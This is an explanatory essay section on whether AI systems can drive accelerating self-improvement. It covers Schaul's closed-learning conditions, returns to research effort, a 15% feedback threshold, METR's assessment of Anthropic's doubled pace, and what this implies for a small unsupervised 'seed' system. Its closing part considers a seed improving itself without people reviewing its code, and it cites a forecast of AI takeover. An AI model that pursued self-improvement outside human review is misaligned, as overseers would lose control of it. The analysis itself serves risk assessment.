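Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks when a closed system could keep improving. He imagines an observer outside the system who judges how well it performs but can't tell it anything. The system therefore has to rely on a substitute for the observer's judgement, such as a reward function. He argues that it can master any ability the observer wants if it meets three conditions:

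- **Feedback:** its internal scores contain enough information to learn from and continue to agree with the observer's judgement.
- **Coverage:** it keeps producing varied enough experience to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** it has enough compute and memory.

In Schaul's example, the observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The system contains a proof checker and a list of theorems and conjectures, and it earns a point for each new theorem it proves. It can also invent smaller results and save them for later proofs, and it might eventually build up enough of these to prove the hypothesis. Today's language models can prove theorems, but they first learn from a huge amount of human mathematics, so their success doesn't test whether a closed system could do the same.

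Mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem because the checker is always right. Schaul argues that no current way of training language models provides good enough feedback for closed learning in general. Predicting the next token only teaches a model to match existing text. Human ratings come from outside the system, and a model trained to imitate them can be fooled, especially by unfamiliar answers.

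He suggests using many narrow "language games", each with its own rules and score, because it is easier to write a reliable score for one game than for everything at once. Another part of the system would choose which games to play and could drop any that taught bad habits, but it would need good judgement too. Chen and colleagues make the related point in their survey that better checkers don't solve the earlier problem of deciding what is worth checking.

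Coverage is also difficult to maintain. A system may never try the behaviour it most needs to learn, even if that behaviour would score well. Training a system on its own output can also make that output less varied, as happened to some of the self-trained models described earlier.

Schaul largely sets aside the question of scale because compute may keep growing. A modest seed system can't count on that growth. A free proof checker would give it sound feedback, and it could invent new conjectures indefinitely. But with so little compute, it might need years to find proofs that a data centre could find in an afternoon.

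## Is the feedback strong enough even in the largest laboratories?

Even a laboratory with a data centre may not have strong enough feedback. The best measurements come from the leading laboratories, because their models already do much of the work of AI research and the companies keep records. But they also have large staffs and enormous amounts of compute, so their results don't carry over directly to a modest seed system.

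### What does more research effort buy?

The return to research is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles, in the long run, each time research effort doubles. In Jones's equation it is λ/β. If AI did all the research and its effort rose in proportion to efficiency, progress would speed up whenever the return was above 1. Many writers call this number *r*, but it isn't the exponent *r* in the growth law, although the two cross 1 at the same point.

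The best-known evidence on how hard ideas are to find comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, which compared the pace of progress in several industries with the research effort behind it. According to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research.

The return on research effort was still high, even though ideas were getting harder to find. The effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or about four doublings. If chips doubled in density every two years over that period, they went through about 21 doublings, so the return was roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort.

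In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways of estimating these effects for software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the estimates for software and AI also imply that progress would not accelerate without some additional feedback, and would slow down with a fixed number of human researchers. This leaves open what happens when better software also provides more researchers.

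In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows. The time for efficiency to double ranged from 25 days for the video game Dota to about 16 months for training image-recognition systems. For language models, they had estimates of 8 months for training and about 4 months for running costs, and settled on 6 months for both. They concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which in their model means that fully automated research would accelerate.

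The result depends heavily on which growth rates go into it. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates for efficiency, and report that staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year. The return is the logarithm of the yearly growth in efficiency divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effort:

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | Return if effort doubles each year | Return if effort triples each year |
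|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Forethought's 6-month doubling | 4-fold | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| All software progress | 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The estimates run from well below 1 to well above it. The first row, which is the most relevant to a seed with little compute, has the lowest returns. That estimate may be too low, because its figure for growth in effort comes from large companies, and research on small models may have grown more slowly. The method also assumes that efficiency and effort have both grown steadily.

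A more serious objection to Forethought's estimate is that it measures research effort by counting people. Companies were also adding chips, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on larger experiments. If so, adding AI researchers without adding compute would achieve less than the past record suggests. Eth and Davidson accept that scarce compute and long training runs would slow progress, but they reply that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient, so each round could keep getting shorter. However, their efficiency figures may understate past progress because they leave out new abilities, such as following instructions, which may have mattered more than doing old tasks with less compute.

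### The 15% threshold

A high return to research isn't enough for acceleration. Better models also have to add enough to the research effort. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much they would have to add, using the Epoch Capabilities Index:

1. Each tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index, so one more point takes about 17% more efficiency.
2. They put the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Once efficiency is 17% higher, effort must therefore also be 17% higher to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate.
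3. If a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by more than that, progress speeds up. If it raises effort by less, progress slows unless the company adds people or compute.

They give the threshold as about 15% because they measure the changes in logarithms. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet the threshold.

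The paper estimates the actual productivity gain per point by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

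The full condition multiplies three numbers:

Return to research × rise in research effort per point × points gained from more efficient algorithms > 1

With logarithms throughout, the product is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. On these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

### How solid is the 9%?

The fourfold productivity gain is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. It also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between two other models.

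Even if the estimate of a fourfold gain for researchers is accurate, total research effort would not quadruple, because research also needs experiments. If people's work made up a third of total effort and the rest stayed fixed, quadrupling it would multiply the total by only about 1.6, or 3% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the figure without relying on people's own reports of their productivity. They multiply the percentage increase in AI researchers that one point is worth by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older data suggest that this increase is roughly 15–30%. At 30%, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 15%, even the whole budget would fall just short. Companies don't publish this share, and the older data may not describe current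 models.

The threshold is uncertain too:

| Assumption | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 15% |
| Return to research of 2 instead of 1 | 8% |
| Return to research of 0.4 instead of 1 | 38% |
| 10 index points per tenfold gain instead of 15 | 23% |

If the return were 2, the estimated 9% would already be enough. The calculation is a reasonable first attempt, but we can't use it to say with much confidence whether the laboratories are above the threshold.

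The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and recent models may add more than earlier ones did. If the first 8 of the 16 points made researchers 1.2 times as productive and the last 8 multiplied that by 3.3, the total gain would still be fourfold, but the gain per point would have risen from about 2% to 15%.

There are good reasons to think something like this is happening. A model has to be fairly capable before it helps with research at all, so moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Companies are also giving AI more of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

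A second loop could add to the main loop. Better AI can find ways to run models with less compute, which lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could push the total above the threshold even if the main loop were too weak on its own. They think the main loop is weak now, because agents in the NanoGPT experiment gained little from larger budgets.

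### What Anthropic has measured

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI model. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's own survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

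METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The survey's problems included its small sample, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

Agents have also done research with little help. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't work as well on full-size models.

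Choosing what to do next seems harder for models. The 64% success rate for Mythos Preview's research decisions came from 129 moments when a human researcher had made a poor choice. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be more useful for catching researchers' mistakes than for replacing their judgement.

These results are better evidence of speed than of feedback strength. To estimate feedback strength, we would need to know how much each new model adds to total research output when staff and compute stay the same. Anthropic has also found that speeding up one job moves the bottleneck to another. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and its staff have more ideas than they can pursue.

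### Progress at twice the old pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provides more direct evidence on speed. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

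Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The lower figure could mean that the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

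METR also tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR had far better access than outsiders usually get, so its judgement deserves a lot of weight. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't check the evidence that would tell us most about feedback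 strength.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from both compute and algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
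2. Finding better algorithms takes both people's work and experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the speed-up needed may be about ten times.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up with the company's internal models. This figure fits the calculation, but self-reports are unreliable, and the assumption that people and experiments matter equally is only a convenient guess.

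The third step bears on feedback strength as well as speed. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so AI has to contribute more and more just to hold the pace at twice the old rate. If the doubled pace lasts for years while staff and compute grow as before, that will be evidence that each new model still adds a good deal to the research effort.

### Can a loop double the pace without sustaining itself?

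The September estimate put the feedback below the threshold, and two months later METR found that progress had doubled. Both results can be true, because a loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster.

As in a chain reaction with a ratio below 1, the loop multiplies whatever people put in. In the September model, a loop with a strength of 0.56 would eventually multiply the pace of progress by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, provided staff and compute kept growing as before. The table shows the result for other gains per point, using the original threshold:

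| Rise in research effort per point | Eventual pace if staff and compute keep growing | If staff and compute stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Same as before | Progress slows |
| 5% | 1.5 times | Progress slows |
| 9% | 2.3 times | Progress slows |
| 12% | 4.5 times | Progress slows |
| More than 15% | Keeps rising | Progress speeds up |

A doubled pace is about what we'd expect from the 9% estimate. But it would also fit a loop above the threshold that had only recently started to speed up, since such a loop has to reach twice the old pace before it can go faster. We can't tell from METR's headline figure which of the two is happening.

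Later measurements could show whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating. If inputs kept growing steadily, it probably isn't strong enough if the pace levelled off at two or three times the old rate, and probably is if the pace went on rising to four, six and ten times. The clearest test would be to freeze staff and compute for a while and see whether progress sped up, but no company has much reason to try this.

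### Anthropic's threshold and the latest forecasts

Anthropic's safety policy has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's position changed quickly. Its August risk report put AI's effect on its research at less than a doubling, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). An unpublished version gave a central estimate just under 2 but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

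In early November, Anthropic warned in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The threshold is about speed, so a company could meet it with a feedback loop that would fade if the company stopped adding people and compute.

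The forecasts have changed too. In August 2025, a group of AI experts and experienced forecasters gave an 8–20% chance that effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Little more than a year later, METR estimated a doubling. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

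The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, responded to METR's report within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Before METR's report, even the most bullish of them had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%.

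The forecast by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) makes an assumption about future feedback but doesn't measure it. In August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described a method they liked, which is to take the speed-up AI gives programmers, subtract 1, and extrapolate how quickly the result doubles. With each doubling, a speed-up of 2 would become 3, then 5, then 9. This is a sensible way to extend a trend, but it will be wrong if the trend changes.

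Paul Christiano has also changed his forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is consistent with his earlier argument that weaker AI would transform the world before the strongest systems arrived. His case against a small project depends on larger projects reaching powerful AI first, which now looks more likely.

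These forecasts aren't independent evidence, since many of them are responses to the same METR report. If the report's main estimate turned out to be too high, several of the forecasts would have to change.

### What does this imply for a weaker start?

Anthropic's feedback loop includes researchers who choose the problems, engineers who fix what breaks, and a growing supply of chips. A fourfold gain in staff productivity measures how well Claude works with this support. A seed without staff has no human productivity to multiply, and it has to make the decisions that people at Anthropic still usually make better than Claude.

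The large laboratories would also have an advantage after full automation. Forethought expects that soon after AI can do all AI research, a leading company could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. A system with a few chips could run only a few AI researchers, so each doubling would take longer even with the same feedback strength.

Suppose the September figures applied to a seed that gets no extra staff or compute, and λ is 0.5. A 9% gain per point would then give a feedback strength of about 0.78 in the growth law, so each doubling of efficiency would take 16% longer than the last. Ten doublings would take about 22 times as long as the first. If the first took a month, the seed could become a thousand times more efficient in under two years, without self-sustaining acceleration. If the first took a year, it would need more than two decades.

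The 9% gain per point probably wouldn't hold for a weak seed. The models available in early 2025 did little or nothing to make good engineers more productive, so at that level an extra point may have added almost nothing to research. The lower return to research at small scale would weaken the loop further. With a return of 0.4, even a 15% gain per point would give the loop only about 40% of the strength it needs.

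Helping an expert at a leading laboratory is hard, however, and a model that can't do it might still be able to improve a small training program that nobody has optimised. A small seed also doesn't need people to review its code or approve its experiments, so it would avoid some of the delays that Anthropic has found. The models people can run on modest hardware keep getting better, so a future seed could start with abilities that only the largest laboratories' models have now.

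We also can't infer the result at one level of ability from the result at another. The rising productivity figures suggest that a more capable model might cross the threshold even if the largest laboratories are now below it. If they are above it, a weaker system could still stall, because AI seems to help research more as its ability increases. To measure a seed's own feedback, researchers would have to run it on a fixed set of chips, without human involvement, and compare how much each version improves the next.
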